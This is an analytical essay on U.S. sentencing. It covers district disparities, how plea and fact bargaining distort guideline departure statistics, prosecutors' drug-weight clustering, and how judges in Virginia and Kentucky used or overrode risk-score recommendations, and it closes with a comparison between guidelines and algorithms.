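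The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Inter-District Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2020) compares districts separately for fraud, drug trafficking, firearms and illegal reentry to reduce the influence of caseload. It covers 340,188 cases from 2005 to 2017, with the same measure of distance as the city study and similar exclusions. Differences between districts grew for all four crimes after *Gall*, but narrowed for illegal reentry after 2011. The Commission attributes this narrowing partly to its 2016 rewrite of the illegal reentry guideline.

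According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, the standard deviation between districts for drug trafficking rose from 7.4 points in the first years after *Booker* to 9.3 after *Gall* and 11.2 after 2011. The 2014 cut in drug offense levels did not bring the districts closer together. Some districts were among the harshest, relative to the guidelines, for all four crimes.

Yang found that the district mattered about twice as much as the judge. After *Gall*, a district one standard deviation harsher than average added 11.3 months to a sentence, after controls for the crime and the defendant's record. Defendants are not assigned to districts at random, so some of that must reflect differences in the cases that the controls missed. When Yang left out cases with a mandatory minimum, the figure fell to 5.2 months, which suggests that prosecutors in different districts charge differently.

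These local differences also predate *Booker*. The standard deviation between districts in the rate of below-range sentences was 12.1 points in 2000–2003, when the guidelines were binding, and 12.9 after *Gall*. Lynch and Omori (2014), in *Legal Change and Sentencing Norms in the Wake of Booker*, found that districts kept their own customary sentences and discounts in drug trafficking cases through successive changes in the law. When the rules changed, courts often reached their usual result in a different way. Sentencing habits may therefore belong to the courthouse as much as to the judge, and a newly appointed judge joins lawyers and probation officers who already know what sentence a case usually gets there.

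Lynch (2019), in *Booker Circumvention*, interviewed people working in four federal districts about how they had adapted to advisory guidelines. They described prosecutors adjusting their charges, both sides negotiating with the likely judge in mind, and lawyers putting more effort into arguing about the individual defendant at sentencing. These accounts do not fit the idea that *Booker* simply freed judges to sentence as they liked. Lynch concluded that judges and lawyers produced the new sentences together, sometimes cooperating and sometimes fighting.

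## Prosecutors, plea bargains and the facts entered in the score

Judges do not initiate many of the sentences that count as departures. In fiscal 2025, federal courts sentenced 28,918 people below the guideline range, and prosecutors had asked for or agreed to the lower sentence in 57.5 percent of those cases. That share seems to have dropped sharply in the following half-year, according to the latest U.S. Sentencing Commission figures.

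| Below-range sentences | Fiscal 2025 | October 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government sought or accepted it | 16,636 (57.5%) | 5,255 (44.5%) |
| Fast-track case, sentence below the lowered range | counted above | 780 (6.6%) |
| Government did not seek it | 12,282 (42.5%) | 5,786 (48.9%) |
| Total | 28,918 | 11,821 |

Most of the drop comes from the relabelling of November 2025, which made the fast-track discount part of the score. Putting the 780 cases and the 1,625 fast-track sentences that now fall inside the range back into the first row raises its total to 7,660, or 23.6 percent of all federal sentences, compared with 25.2 percent in 2025. The share of sentences that the government did not seek hardly changed, from 18.6 percent in 2025 to 17.9 percent in the half-year.

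Even these sentences were not all defeats for the prosecutor, because a prosecutor who says nothing counts as not having sought the sentence. For 2025, the U.S. Sentencing Commission also published what courts wrote on their forms about each side's position. Of the 12,282 sentences, 5,771 followed a defense request that the prosecutor opposed, and 2,807 followed one that the prosecutor did not oppose. For most of the rest, courts recorded no request from either side or gave no information. Judges therefore went below the range over a recorded objection in at least 8.7 percent of all federal cases, far below the 48.5 percent of sentences outside the range.

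### Cooperation, fast-track programs and binding pleas

The prosecutor decides whether a defendant's help was worth a cooperation motion, and only then can the judge decide how far below the range to go. Prosecutors' offices differ widely in how often they file these motions, which can reverse the result of a comparison between courts.

| Fiscal 2025 | Cases | Within range | Cooperation departures | Within range, without cooperation cases |
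|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Dakota | 325 | 38.5% | 35.7% | 59.8% |
| South Dakota | 504 | 55.0% | 0.4% | 55.2% |

By the published rate, South Dakota's judges follow the guidelines much more often than North Dakota's. Excluding cooperation cases, North Dakota's judges follow them slightly more often. The two districts may handle different crimes, and South Dakota's prosecutors may reward cooperation in some other way, since courts there used variances almost twice as often as North Dakota's.

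Arizona and Southern California accounted for 2,916 of the 4,012 fast-track departures (discounts for quick guilty pleas) in 2025, or 73 percent. In Arizona, the within-range rate rose from 37.1 percent in fiscal 2025 to 63.5 percent in the next half-year. The new way of counting the discount probably explains most of the rise, though the mix of cases may have changed too.

In a federal binding plea, the judge can accept or reject the agreed sentence or range but cannot change it. If the judge rejects it, the defendant may withdraw the guilty plea. Until recently, the Commission reported on binding pleas only for sentences outside the guideline range. Of the 25,598 cases in its new tables, which cover October 2025 to March 2026, 3,424 (13.4 percent) had a binding plea and 590 went to trial.

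About 52 percent of the binding pleas produced a sentence within the range, and 41 percent produced one below it for reasons other than cooperation. In both groups, the judge accepted a deal, so whether a case counts as following the guidelines or departing from them depends on the sentence the lawyers agreed on. In 322 of these cases, the Commission classified the sentence as a reduction the government had not sought, although the government had signed a binding agreement. Some of those agreements may have set only a span of months and left the judge to choose within it.

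### What Minnesota's prosecutors wanted

Minnesota's courts can report the prosecutor's position when they explain a departure. In 2024, judges kept someone out of prison in 2,211 cases where the guidelines recommended a prison sentence. The prosecutor had recommended the departure, agreed to it or not objected in 64 percent of these cases and had objected in 14 percent, according to the Minnesota Sentencing Guidelines Commission. Courts reported no position in the other 22 percent.

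Prosecutors were recorded as objecting in about 310 cases, or 2 percent of all felony sentences that year. Even if every prosecutor whose position is missing had also objected, the figure would be under 6 percent, a small part of the 28.5 percent departure rate.

Prosecutors objected to 5 percent of these departures for failing to register as a predatory offender, 18 percent for second-degree assault and 21 percent for identity theft. They also rarely objected to shorter prison terms. From 2015 to 2024, 35 percent of people sent to prison for first-degree aggravated robbery got a term below the range, and the prosecutor objected in only 7 percent of those cases.

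Prosecutors did not contest most of these departures, but this does not establish that they caused them. A prosecutor who does not object has not necessarily agreed, and may stay quiet because the judge is known to be lenient and an objection would fail. Schanzenbach and Tiller (2005), in *Strategic Judging Under the United States Sentencing Guidelines*, make the same point about federal plea agreements, which lawyers write with a particular judge in mind. Prosecutors might have made different offers if the cases had been before different judges.

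### Settling the facts before the score

Lawyers can also reach the sentence they want by changing what goes into the score, in which case no departure appears in the statistics.

Our bank robber faces 117–125 months if the prosecutor charges the gun separately, and 57–71 months if the gun only adds levels to the robbery. If the two sides sign a statement of facts that leaves out the gun, and the judge accepts it, the range is 33–41 months. A sentence at the bottom of any of these ranges counts as following the guidelines, and the longest of these sentences is about three and a half times the shortest.

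Ilene Nagel and Stephen Schulhofer did early fieldwork on this kind of bargaining, soon after the federal guidelines took effect. They interviewed people in four jurisdictions, which they had not picked at random. Most cases followed the guidelines, but in an identifiable minority the parties got around them, in one of these ways:

- *Date bargaining*: they agreed that the crime took place before November 1987, so that the guidelines did not apply.
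- *Charge bargaining*: the prosecutor dropped a charge or never brought it.
- *Fact bargaining*: they left out or misstated a fact that would have raised the score, such as a gun or the weight of the drugs.
- *Guideline-factor bargaining*: they agreed on an adjustment, such as a reduction for a minor role, that the evidence did not support.

The size of that minority is hard to estimate. Criminal Legal News reports that a study from before *Booker* found that the parties circumvented the guidelines in 20 to 30 percent of cases. It also cites the law professor Thea Johnson's 2019 finding that "hidden departures" are common in federal courts. Such estimates are rough because researchers depend on lawyers to describe conduct that the guidelines forbid, and four hand-picked courthouses may not resemble the other ninety.

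The judge is supposed to guard against fact bargains, and can score a fact that neither side wants scored, as the trial judge did in the Roberts robbery case. But the probation officer prepares the presentence report partly in consultation with the prosecutor. In *United States v. Green* (2004), a federal trial court in Boston described "repeated instances of illegal fact bargaining" in one of the cases before it, and complained that it could "do little more than explain what's going on". Charge bargains are even harder to stop, because a judge cannot add a charge that the prosecutor left out.

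The number of recorded departures in Minnesota also depends on how a felony case ends in a misdemeanor sentence. A misdemeanor sentence for a felony conviction counts as a departure. If the felony has a misdemeanor version, the prosecutor can amend the charge instead, and the case never enters the felony statistics.

### Drug weights at 280 grams

Bargains like these usually lower the score. Some prosecutors also seem to raise it, and the best evidence comes from a change in the law on crack cocaine. Until 2010, 50 grams triggered a ten-year mandatory minimum. The Fair Sentencing Act raised the threshold to 280 grams, a quantity that had never been common in court records. Tuttle (2025), in *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing*, checked whether cases began to cluster at that amount.

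Tuttle studied 50,273 crack cases. The recorded weight was 280 to 290 grams in about 0.5 percent of the cases from 1999–2010 and in 3.8 percent of those from 2011–2015. The share rose by 3.4 percentage points for Black and Hispanic defendants and by 1.4 points for white defendants.

The recorded drug weight can differ from what the police seized. A prosecutor can count earlier sales described in an informant's testimony, or hold one member of a conspiracy responsible for drugs that the whole group sold. Increasing the weight from 200 grams to 280 raises the minimum sentence from five years to ten.

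Most of the additional cases at 280 grams seem to have moved up from lower weights. Tuttle found that the drop in cases between 50 and 280 grams could account for about 80 percent of the increase, with a margin of error from 48 to 114 percent. An earlier explanation for clusters like this was that lawyers negotiate weights down to the threshold, in which case the additional cases should have come from above 280 grams. Some of this downward bargaining may also have occurred.

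Tuttle's data also point to prosecutors rather than dealers or the police. Drug seizures and surveys of drug use and selling do not explain the cluster, but it appears in prosecutors' case files, where about 30 percent of prosecutors were responsible for the rise. In 2013 the Supreme Court held in *Alleyne v. United States* that any fact triggering a mandatory minimum must be proved to the stricter standard used for convictions and, at trial, decided by a jury. The share of cases at 280–290 grams in those files fell from 9.1 percent in 2011–2013 to 6.8 percent in 2014–2016. If the weights had been accurate, the stricter standard should have made less difference.

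The racial gap in the clustering is harder to explain. Before 2010, recorded weights between 60 and 280 grams had nearly the same distribution for each group, which suggests that people in each group had sold similar amounts. The gap was larger in states with more racial animus, measured by how often people searched Google for a racial slur. That is a correlation between states, and Tuttle calls the evidence of prejudice suggestive.

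Researchers also disagree about how much the extra grams mattered. Tuttle found longer sentences just above the threshold, but another comparison of people on either side of it found no jump in sentences for crack, because these defendants were already getting long sentences for other reasons, often their criminal records.

Reducing charges has also had uncertain effects on sentences. In 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder told federal prosecutors to stop charging mandatory minimums against low-level, nonviolent drug defendants. In *Mandatory Minimums and Federal Sentences*, Didwania finds that prosecutors largely complied, but finds only weak evidence that those defendants' sentences fell. Courts seem to have imposed much the same sentences without the mandatory minimum charges.

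### Whether judges shade the facts too

Judges rule on disputed facts, so they can also change the score. Appeal courts overturn a finding of fact only for clear error, while a departure raises a legal question that they have examined more closely. Schanzenbach and Tiller reasoned that a judge who wanted a shorter sentence but feared reversal would use findings of fact to lower the score instead of departing.

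They tested this on 365,062 federal sentences from 1992 to 2001. The public data do not name the judge, so they used changes in the share of each district's judges appointed by Democratic presidents. They expected those judges to prefer shorter sentences for violent, theft and drug crimes.

Schanzenbach and Tiller found that Democratic and Republican appointees gave similar sentences in cases with the same final offense level. When they instead compared cases by base offense level, which is set before any adjustments, they estimated that an all-Democratic bench would give sentences about seven months shorter for these crimes than an all-Republican one. The average sentence was 70 months. In the 147,589 cases without any departure, the gap was 7.8 months. A comparison of departure rates would have missed this gap, because all of those cases count as following the guidelines.

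The evidence is weaker for the other half of the theory, that judges use findings of fact instead of departures when departing is risky. Outside cooperation cases, Democratic appointees made larger departure cuts than Republican appointees, by about 6.6 months, only where Democratic appointees also held a majority on the appeal court. But the gap between the two groups in offense levels was about the same whichever party's appointees held that majority. If judges had been replacing departures with findings of fact, the gap in offense levels should have been wider where departures were more likely to be overturned.

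That makes the study easier to reconcile with the comparison of sentences from 1999 to 2004, which found no sign that judges lowered offense levels or criminal history scores after the Feeney Amendment made departures harder in 2003. If judges shaded the facts to a similar degree before and after the amendment, the comparison would show no change.

Small amounts of evasion would also be hard to detect in the Feeney result. If the amendment prevented five departures in every 100 cases, and judges replaced each one with a two-level cut in the offense level, the average offense level would fall by only 0.1. Congress and the Commission were raising the levels for fraud and sex offenses at the time, which could have hidden a drop that small.

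Judges probably differ consistently in how they score cases, but a large switch from departures to fact-finding in response to stricter review seems unlikely. Some of the consistent differences may come from the lawyers, since the data don't distinguish a stipulation about the drug weight or the defendant's role from a judge's own finding. Schanzenbach and Tiller's estimate for drug crimes also fell from 1.26 offense levels to 0.56 when they allowed for separate trends in each type of crime.

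A later study, *Reviewing the Sentencing Guidelines*, matched offenders with identified judges and proposed publishing such data. It also proposed appeal panels of mixed ideology, which would make it harder for a judge to count on a sympathetic panel.

### Errors in both directions

Suppose two courthouses each handle 100 robberies like our robber's, and in 20 of them everyone, including the judge, thinks 36 months is right. In the first courthouse, the lawyers leave out the gun in those cases, so the range becomes 33–41 months and the within-range rate is 100 percent. In the second, they report the gun and jointly ask for a variance, so the rate is 80 percent. The defendants serve the same sentences in both courthouses, but the second has more accurate records despite its lower rate.

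The departure rate therefore overstates how often judges reject the recommendation, because it includes departures that prosecutors requested. It also understates, perhaps by a lot, how often sentences differ from what the guidelines would recommend on the true facts. Just before *Booker*, about 70 percent of federal sentences were within range. If the estimate of 20 to 30 percent circumvention held for those years, and all of those cases counted as within range, only 40 to 50 percent of sentences would have followed the guidelines on the true facts. The actual share was probably higher, because some circumvented cases must also have ended in departures.

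*Booker* gave lawyers less reason to hide a bargain, since they can now openly ask for a variance. Part of the fall in the within-range rate after 2005 may therefore come from bargains that lawyers would previously have hidden, though nobody has measured how much. Mandatory minimums are still binding, so lawyers still have reason to bargain over drug weights and gun charges. A ten-year minimum based on a raised drug weight still normally counts as a within-range sentence.

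## Risk scores in court, and how far the comparison with algorithms holds

Some courts also give judges a risk score, a statistical estimate of a person's chance of reoffending or missing court. At least 28 states use risk scores at sentencing, and at least six use them statewide in setting bail, according to Stevenson and Doleac (2018). A risk score turns facts into points, as a guideline does, but the points are meant to predict what the person will do. Virginia puts the guideline and the risk score on the same set of forms, so a judge can follow or ignore each one in the same case.

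### The tick box below the guideline range

When Virginia abolished parole, it expected violent offenders to need more of its prison beds. To make room, the legislature asked the sentencing commission to recommend alternatives to prison for the 25 percent of nonviolent offenders least likely to reoffend. Analysts studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders and built a checklist from the facts that best predicted a new felony conviction within three years. Judges across the state have received its results since July 2002. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) reports that in the first statewide version, being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more earlier terms in custody added only nine.

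Only people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offenses can get a score, and only if the guidelines recommend jail or prison. A current or past violent felony rules a person out, as does a mandatory minimum. If the score is low enough, the person filling in the worksheet ticks a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", just below the guideline range. The exact score is on a later page, and the form gives no probability of reoffending.

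Suppose the guidelines recommend 16 months in prison for a woman convicted of possessing heroin, and someone has ticked the box recommending an alternative punishment. The judge can give her the 16 months, three months in jail, or probation, and the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) counts any of these as "strict" concurrence.

In fiscal 2025, the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission received risk scores for 4,225 people. Forty-nine percent of them were recommended for an alternative sentence, and judges gave one to 49.3 percent of those recommended.

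| Fiscal 2025 | People scored | Alternative, as recommended | Within the ordinary range | Below | Above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 3,111 | 25.1% | 63.4% | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Larceny | 735 | 15.8% | 71.7% | 6.4% | 6.1% |
| Fraud | 379 | 34.0% | 55.2% | 7.7% | 3.2% |
| All | 4,225 | 24.3% | 64.1% | 6.6% | 5.0% |

The published concurrence rate for these cases is 88.4 percent, higher than the 81.4 percent for the guidelines as a whole, although judges turned down the recommended alternative about half the time. If each refusal counted as a departure, the rate would fall to between 64 and 75 percent, depending on how many of the people denied an alternative also got a sentence outside the range. Even where judges followed the recommendation, a third of the people got less than a year in jail instead of prison.

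Judges therefore followed the guideline about four times in five and the risk recommendation about half the time. One likely reason is that judges must explain in writing to the commission when they leave the range, but not when they ignore the tick box and sentence inside the range. The guideline also mostly describes what judges already do in similar cases, and it recommends custody for everyone who gets a score, whereas a judge has to be more lenient than usual to follow the tick box.

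The share of people recommended for an alternative has risen far above the 25 percent the legislature wanted. In its 2025 report, the commission proposed a new score for fraud and larceny, partly because the state had since raised the value at which theft becomes a felony to $1,000. Analysts need to trace people's later convictions for several years, but many people sentenced long enough ago would not be felons under today's law. The commission therefore matched people sentenced in fiscal 2022–2024 with similar people sentenced in 2015–2018, whose later records it could follow. Of 4,620 eligible recent offenders, 1,775 were usable. The new score was due to take effect in July 2026 unless the legislature intervened. It does not cover drug offenders, who make up almost three-quarters of the people scored.

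### What the score changed

People just below the cutoff are nearly identical to people just above it, except for the tick in the box. Stevenson and Doleac compared the two groups, much as the Maryland researchers compared correct and incorrect worksheets. Those just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter, so the box itself changed sentences. Age, race and criminal record did not jump at the cutoff, as they might have if prosecutors had been adjusting scores to get a particular result.

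In those years judges gave an alternative to 44 percent of the people recommended for one, but also to 16 percent of the people whose scores were too high for a recommendation. Some of the 44 percent would surely have got one anyway, so the recommendation's effect is smaller than the rate at which judges followed it.

The score was meant to reduce the number of people in custody, but it did not. Stevenson and Doleac found that the chance of incarceration and the length of sentences changed no more for people eligible for a score than for those who were not. Judges had evidently become harsher with people the score did not recommend for an alternative to incarceration. Sentences rose by about 10 percent for the fifth of defendants with the highest predicted risk and fell by about 7 percent for the fifth with the lowest.

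The share of offenders with a new felony conviction within three years did not fall, although giving longer sentences to riskier people should prevent some crime. The main estimate is a rise of about one percentage point. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again found no detectable gain in public safety and no drop in incarceration.

Part of the explanation is that judges did not want to lock up young people. Among defendants with the same score and the same guideline recommendation, those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than older ones to get an alternative to incarceration. Youth raises the score a great deal, so these judges were partly offsetting one of its main components. Even so, after the state adopted the score, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences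 became about 12 percent longer. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the increases were 15 percentage points and roughly 50 percent.

Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a shorter sentence, because young people are less mature and so less to blame, but in a risk score youth counts toward a longer one. Judges who departed from the score for a 20-year-old may have agreed that the risk was high, so it would be a mistake to count their leniency as bad prediction.

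Stevenson and Doleac found no change in the statewide gap between Black and white defendants, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out an increase of up to 12 percent in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. Among the half of judges who responded most to the box, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17 percent relative to white defendants'. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more willing to overlook a high score when the defendant was white.

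The influence of the box faded quickly. The difference at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, and in most later years it was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of low-risk people who got an alternative fell from 45–50 percent in the early years to 35–40 percent by 2017. It has since returned to 49.3 percent, but that is weak evidence that judges came to trust the score again, because over the same period they also became more likely to give probation to people for whom the guidelines recommended more than six months. They may simply have become more lenient.

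Among individual judges, the strictest gave an alternative to about 20 percent of low-risk offenders and the most lenient to almost 70 percent, according to Stevenson and Doleac. Some of the strict judges may have had few local programs to send people to. Concurrence with the guidelines themselves varied less across circuits in fiscal 2025, from 63.3 percent in the Arlington circuit to 89.7 percent around Radford, but circuit averages hide differences between judges.

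Virginia has a second risk score, for sex offenses, which works in the other direction. A high score raises the top of the guideline range by 50, 100 or 300 percent and leaves the bottom unchanged. In the first years, people just above the lowest cutoff got sentences about 34 percent longer than people just below it. Judges now seem to ignore the score. In fiscal 2025 it raised the top of the range for 133 people, and judges sentenced eight of them within the added part of the range. In total, judges went above the ordinary range for 18 of the 133 (14 percent), compared with 55 of the 308 people whose range the score had not changed (18 percent).

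### Kentucky's default

In a bail decision, unlike in sentencing, the judge decides only whether the person should wait for trial in jail and, if not, on what conditions to release them. Kentucky has scored people at this stage since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. In June 2011 a new law required judges to consider the score and made release without money bail the default for everyone at low or moderate risk.

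The score ran from 0 to 24 points. A score of up to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 or more high. Within 24 hours of an arrest, a court employee phoned a judge, described the case and gave the risk level but not the points. The judge decided in a few minutes, and could override the default by saying something as short as "flight risk".

The release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by four percentage points, from 63 to 67 percent. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the default. Within a couple of years, the rate was lower than before the law. The median judge granted release without money bail to only 37 percent of these defendants, overruling the default almost two-thirds of the time. Some judges granted it to more than 70 percent, while others hardly ever granted it.

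The use of money bail changed more than the release rate did, because many people had already been paying to get out. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the initial effect had worn off, Stevenson told The Intercept (2020). The article also reports that judges were more likely to override a moderate score and demand cash from Black defendants than from white ones.

Kentucky's legislature made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk cases, which were about 90 percent of the total. Before the law, judges had released only 32 percent of people without money bail. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2025) calculates that a cutoff matching existing practice would have been around 4 points instead of 14, and calls the choice of 14 a policy decision that did not follow from the predictions. Virginia's judges had similarly resisted when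 a statute multiplied the guideline scores of people with violent records.

Kentucky has since switched to the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on nine risk factors. Judges must still weigh the factors listed in the state's bail law, according to the Kentucky Court of Justice (2026).

### Cover from blame

Kentucky's judges overruled most of the new recommendations, but the recommendations still changed many decisions. Judges could already hear a person's risk level before the law changed in June 2011. The change left the score the same and mainly added advice on what to do about it. Albright used this to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it, comparing low- and moderate-risk cases, which now came with advice, with high-risk cases, which did not.

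Release without money bail became about 50 percent more common in cases with a recommendation. Part of the increase could have come from judges who had never asked for the risk level and now had to hear it. Albright estimated that judges were already using the level in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the rest, Albright estimated the effect of the recommendation alone at 30–40 percent for cases near the cutoff. Another check used people arrested for misdemeanors who had no risk factors. A judge learns nothing from hearing that such a person is low risk, yet their rate of release without money bail also rose, by about 15 points.

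Albright's explanation is that a recommendation shifts blame. In a simplified form, the judge compares two costs:

cost of release = chance of a new arrest or missed court date × blame for having released the person

cost of money bail = chance that the person stays in jail × cost of jailing someone

Suppose a person has a 20 percent chance of causing trouble if released, and the judge would then receive 10 units of blame. The expected blame is 2 units. With money bail, the person has a 50 percent chance of staying in jail, which the judge weighs the same as 3 units of blame, for an expected total of 1.5. The judge sets money bail. If the law recommends release, the judge can point to the law when something goes wrong, and the blame might fall to 6 units. The expected blame for release is then 1.2 units, so the judge releases the person, although the risk has not changed.

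The same idea could explain an odd result from Virginia's score for sex offenses. The score could only authorize longer sentences, but sentences for rape fell by about 24 percent after its introduction. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score made leniency easier to defend. A 2024 study that Albright cites found that federal immigration officers released about half as many people after their software stopped recommending release, though the software's predictions changed at the same time.

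Fear of blame can also push judges to follow harsh recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* studied bail judges who face competitive partisan elections and found that they were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk people just before the vote. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and how often released people got into trouble changed little. The judges had the same scores throughout, so the increase came from the election.

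### Feature by feature

Virginia's tick box and Kentucky's default differ from the federal guidelines in several ways that could affect how closely judges follow them.

| | Federal guidelines | Virginia's score for nonviolent offenders | Kentucky's score, 2011–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to start from it | Judge must calculate the range first | Judge must review the worksheets | Judge must consider the level |
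| Reason for not following it | Specific and in writing | None, if the sentence is in the guideline range | A few words by phone |
| Outside check | Appeal | None | None |
| What the judge sees | Every point | A tick box, with the points on a later page | Low, moderate or high |
| Judge's tenure | Life | Eight years, renewable by the legislature | Elected |
| Time | Weeks | Ordinary felony sentencing | Minutes |
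| Who supplies the facts | Probation officer, with both sides able to object | Prosecutor or probation officer | Court employee |
| Whether the outcome tests it | No | Yes, by new convictions | Yes, by arrests and missed court dates |

Requiring judges to start from the number should make them follow it more, since they can't avoid seeing it. But if Albright's 80 percent estimate is right, most Kentucky judges were using the risk level before they had to, so the requirement could affect only the remaining fifth of cases. The requirement to calculate the federal range may have more effect, because the range is itself a sentence, while a risk level such as "moderate" gives the judge no figure to stay close to.

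Having to give reasons should also push judges toward the recommendation, and Virginia's two rates fit that idea. But the requirement is less strict in practice than it sounds, since in fiscal 2025 the commission could not find a reason for 621 of 3,601 guideline departures, or 17 percent. Appeals seem to matter less. Virginia's judges follow the guidelines about 80 percent of the time even though their compliance cannot be appealed, and federal departure rates hardly changed when *Koon* loosened appellate review. Since 2009 Virginia's legislators have also formally considered a judge's guideline compliance when deciding on reappointment, but the compliance rate had already been near 80 percent for years.

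It is hard to predict whether judges would follow a score more or less often if they could see its formula. They may trust points they can check, but they can also see what the points leave out, or what they count that a judge would rather not. Judges in Virginia and Kentucky often ignored scores that came from simple checklists, so secrecy can't be the reason. Some courts use commercial scores, such as COMPAS, whose formulas defendants cannot examine. The Virginia and Kentucky records don't show whether judges would follow those scores more or less often.

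There is little evidence that experienced judges rely less on recommendations, although they have their own sense of the usual sentence and should need them less. Federal judges appointed after *Booker* sentenced outside the guideline range somewhat more often than their longer-serving colleagues, the opposite of the expected pattern, but those colleagues had worked under binding guidelines. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no reliable link between a judge's experience and the influence of the tick box. A study summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute attributes much of judges' resistance to risk scores to the organizations they work in. If so, a judge's years on the bench may matter less than the courthouse they work in, as seems to be the case in federal sentencing.

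Tenure probably affects judges' use of risk scores more than their use of guidelines. An elected judge has more to fear from releasing someone who then commits a crime than from jailing someone who would have been harmless, a mistake that never comes to light. That should make elected judges less likely to follow a recommendation of leniency, as in Kentucky, and more likely to follow a recommendation to detain. Stevenson and Doleac point to New Jersey, where the governor appoints judges and the jail population dropped sharply after a bail reform that included a risk score. The reform changed much else, so the drop can't be credited to the score or to the way judges are chosen.

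Comparing Kentucky's judges with federal judges gives little support to the idea that haste by itself makes people defer to a score. Kentucky's judges had only minutes for each case, yet they overruled the default in most cases. A hurried judge can fall back on habit as easily as on a recommendation, and Kentucky's judges were used to setting money bail. Federal judges have weeks and still sentence within the guideline range about half the time. The two groups also differ in the other ways shown in the table, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time.

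The source of the facts affects the recorded rate of following more than it affects how judges behave. A person's age and past convictions are harder to bargain over than a gun or a drug weight, and the Virginia data show no sign of tampering at the cutoff. But lawyers can leave the score out. In Stevenson and Doleac's data, only about 70 percent of seemingly eligible people had one, and commission staff said it was most often missing when a plea deal had fixed the sentence. The published rate is therefore probably a little more informative for the risk score than for the guidelines, since it covers fewer cases in which the judge merely approved a deal.

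The biggest difference between risk scores and sentencing guidelines is that a risk score can turn out to be wrong. If a person labelled low risk is convicted again within three years, the prediction failed, but nobody can discover later that 60 months was the correct sentence for our bank robber. Bail comes closest to having a right answer, because its legal aim is only to set the lowest bail that will bring the person back to court and keep the public safe. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that, in the bail setting it studied, 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than if they had chosen at random.

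Because new convictions can be counted, judges should in principle come to follow a score that predicts them better than they do, but they may never notice that it does. Virginia's score explained less than 2 percent of the variation in new convictions among people who stayed out of custody, and a more complex model that Stevenson and Doleac built did no better. The tenth of people with the highest scores were still about 14 percentage points more likely to get a new conviction than the tenth with the lowest, which matters across thousands of cases. A judge who sees a few dozen such people a year, and seldom learns what became of them, would have trouble noticing the difference.

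### Whether a guideline is an early algorithm

Albright regards sentencing guidelines as a simpler forerunner of today's algorithmic recommendations. On this view, both give a judge structured advice and leave the decision open, and the Maryland worksheet errors and the Kentucky default both show advice changing decisions separately from any information it carries. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in Congress, defines an automated decision system broadly enough to include any computation that helps a person decide, so a sentencing grid would arguably qualify.

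The argument against the comparison is that a guideline range predicts nothing, so a judge can disagree with it without disputing any fact, while a risk score is a forecast about one person drawn from the records of others. Many judges seem to feel this difference. One judge, asked about the score, said "I also don't go to psychics". In a survey of Virginia judges that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half said they always or almost always considered the risk score, and 38 percent said they relied mainly on their own experience.

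Both positions are partly right, because a risk tool has two parts. The first is a prediction, which has no counterpart in a guideline. The second is a rule that someone chooses for turning the prediction into advice. Kentucky could have recommended release for people below 4 points or below 14 without changing any predictions. This rule is a policy in the same sense as a guideline, and the sentencing record is most useful for understanding it. In both Virginia and Kentucky, judges resisted most when the advice was far from their existing practice.

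By the same reasoning, software trained on past sentences to suggest new ones would be more like Virginia's guidelines than the state's risk score, because it would estimate what judges usually do. Judges would probably agree with it often, but as with Virginia's 81 percent agreement rate, that would be poor evidence that the software influenced them.
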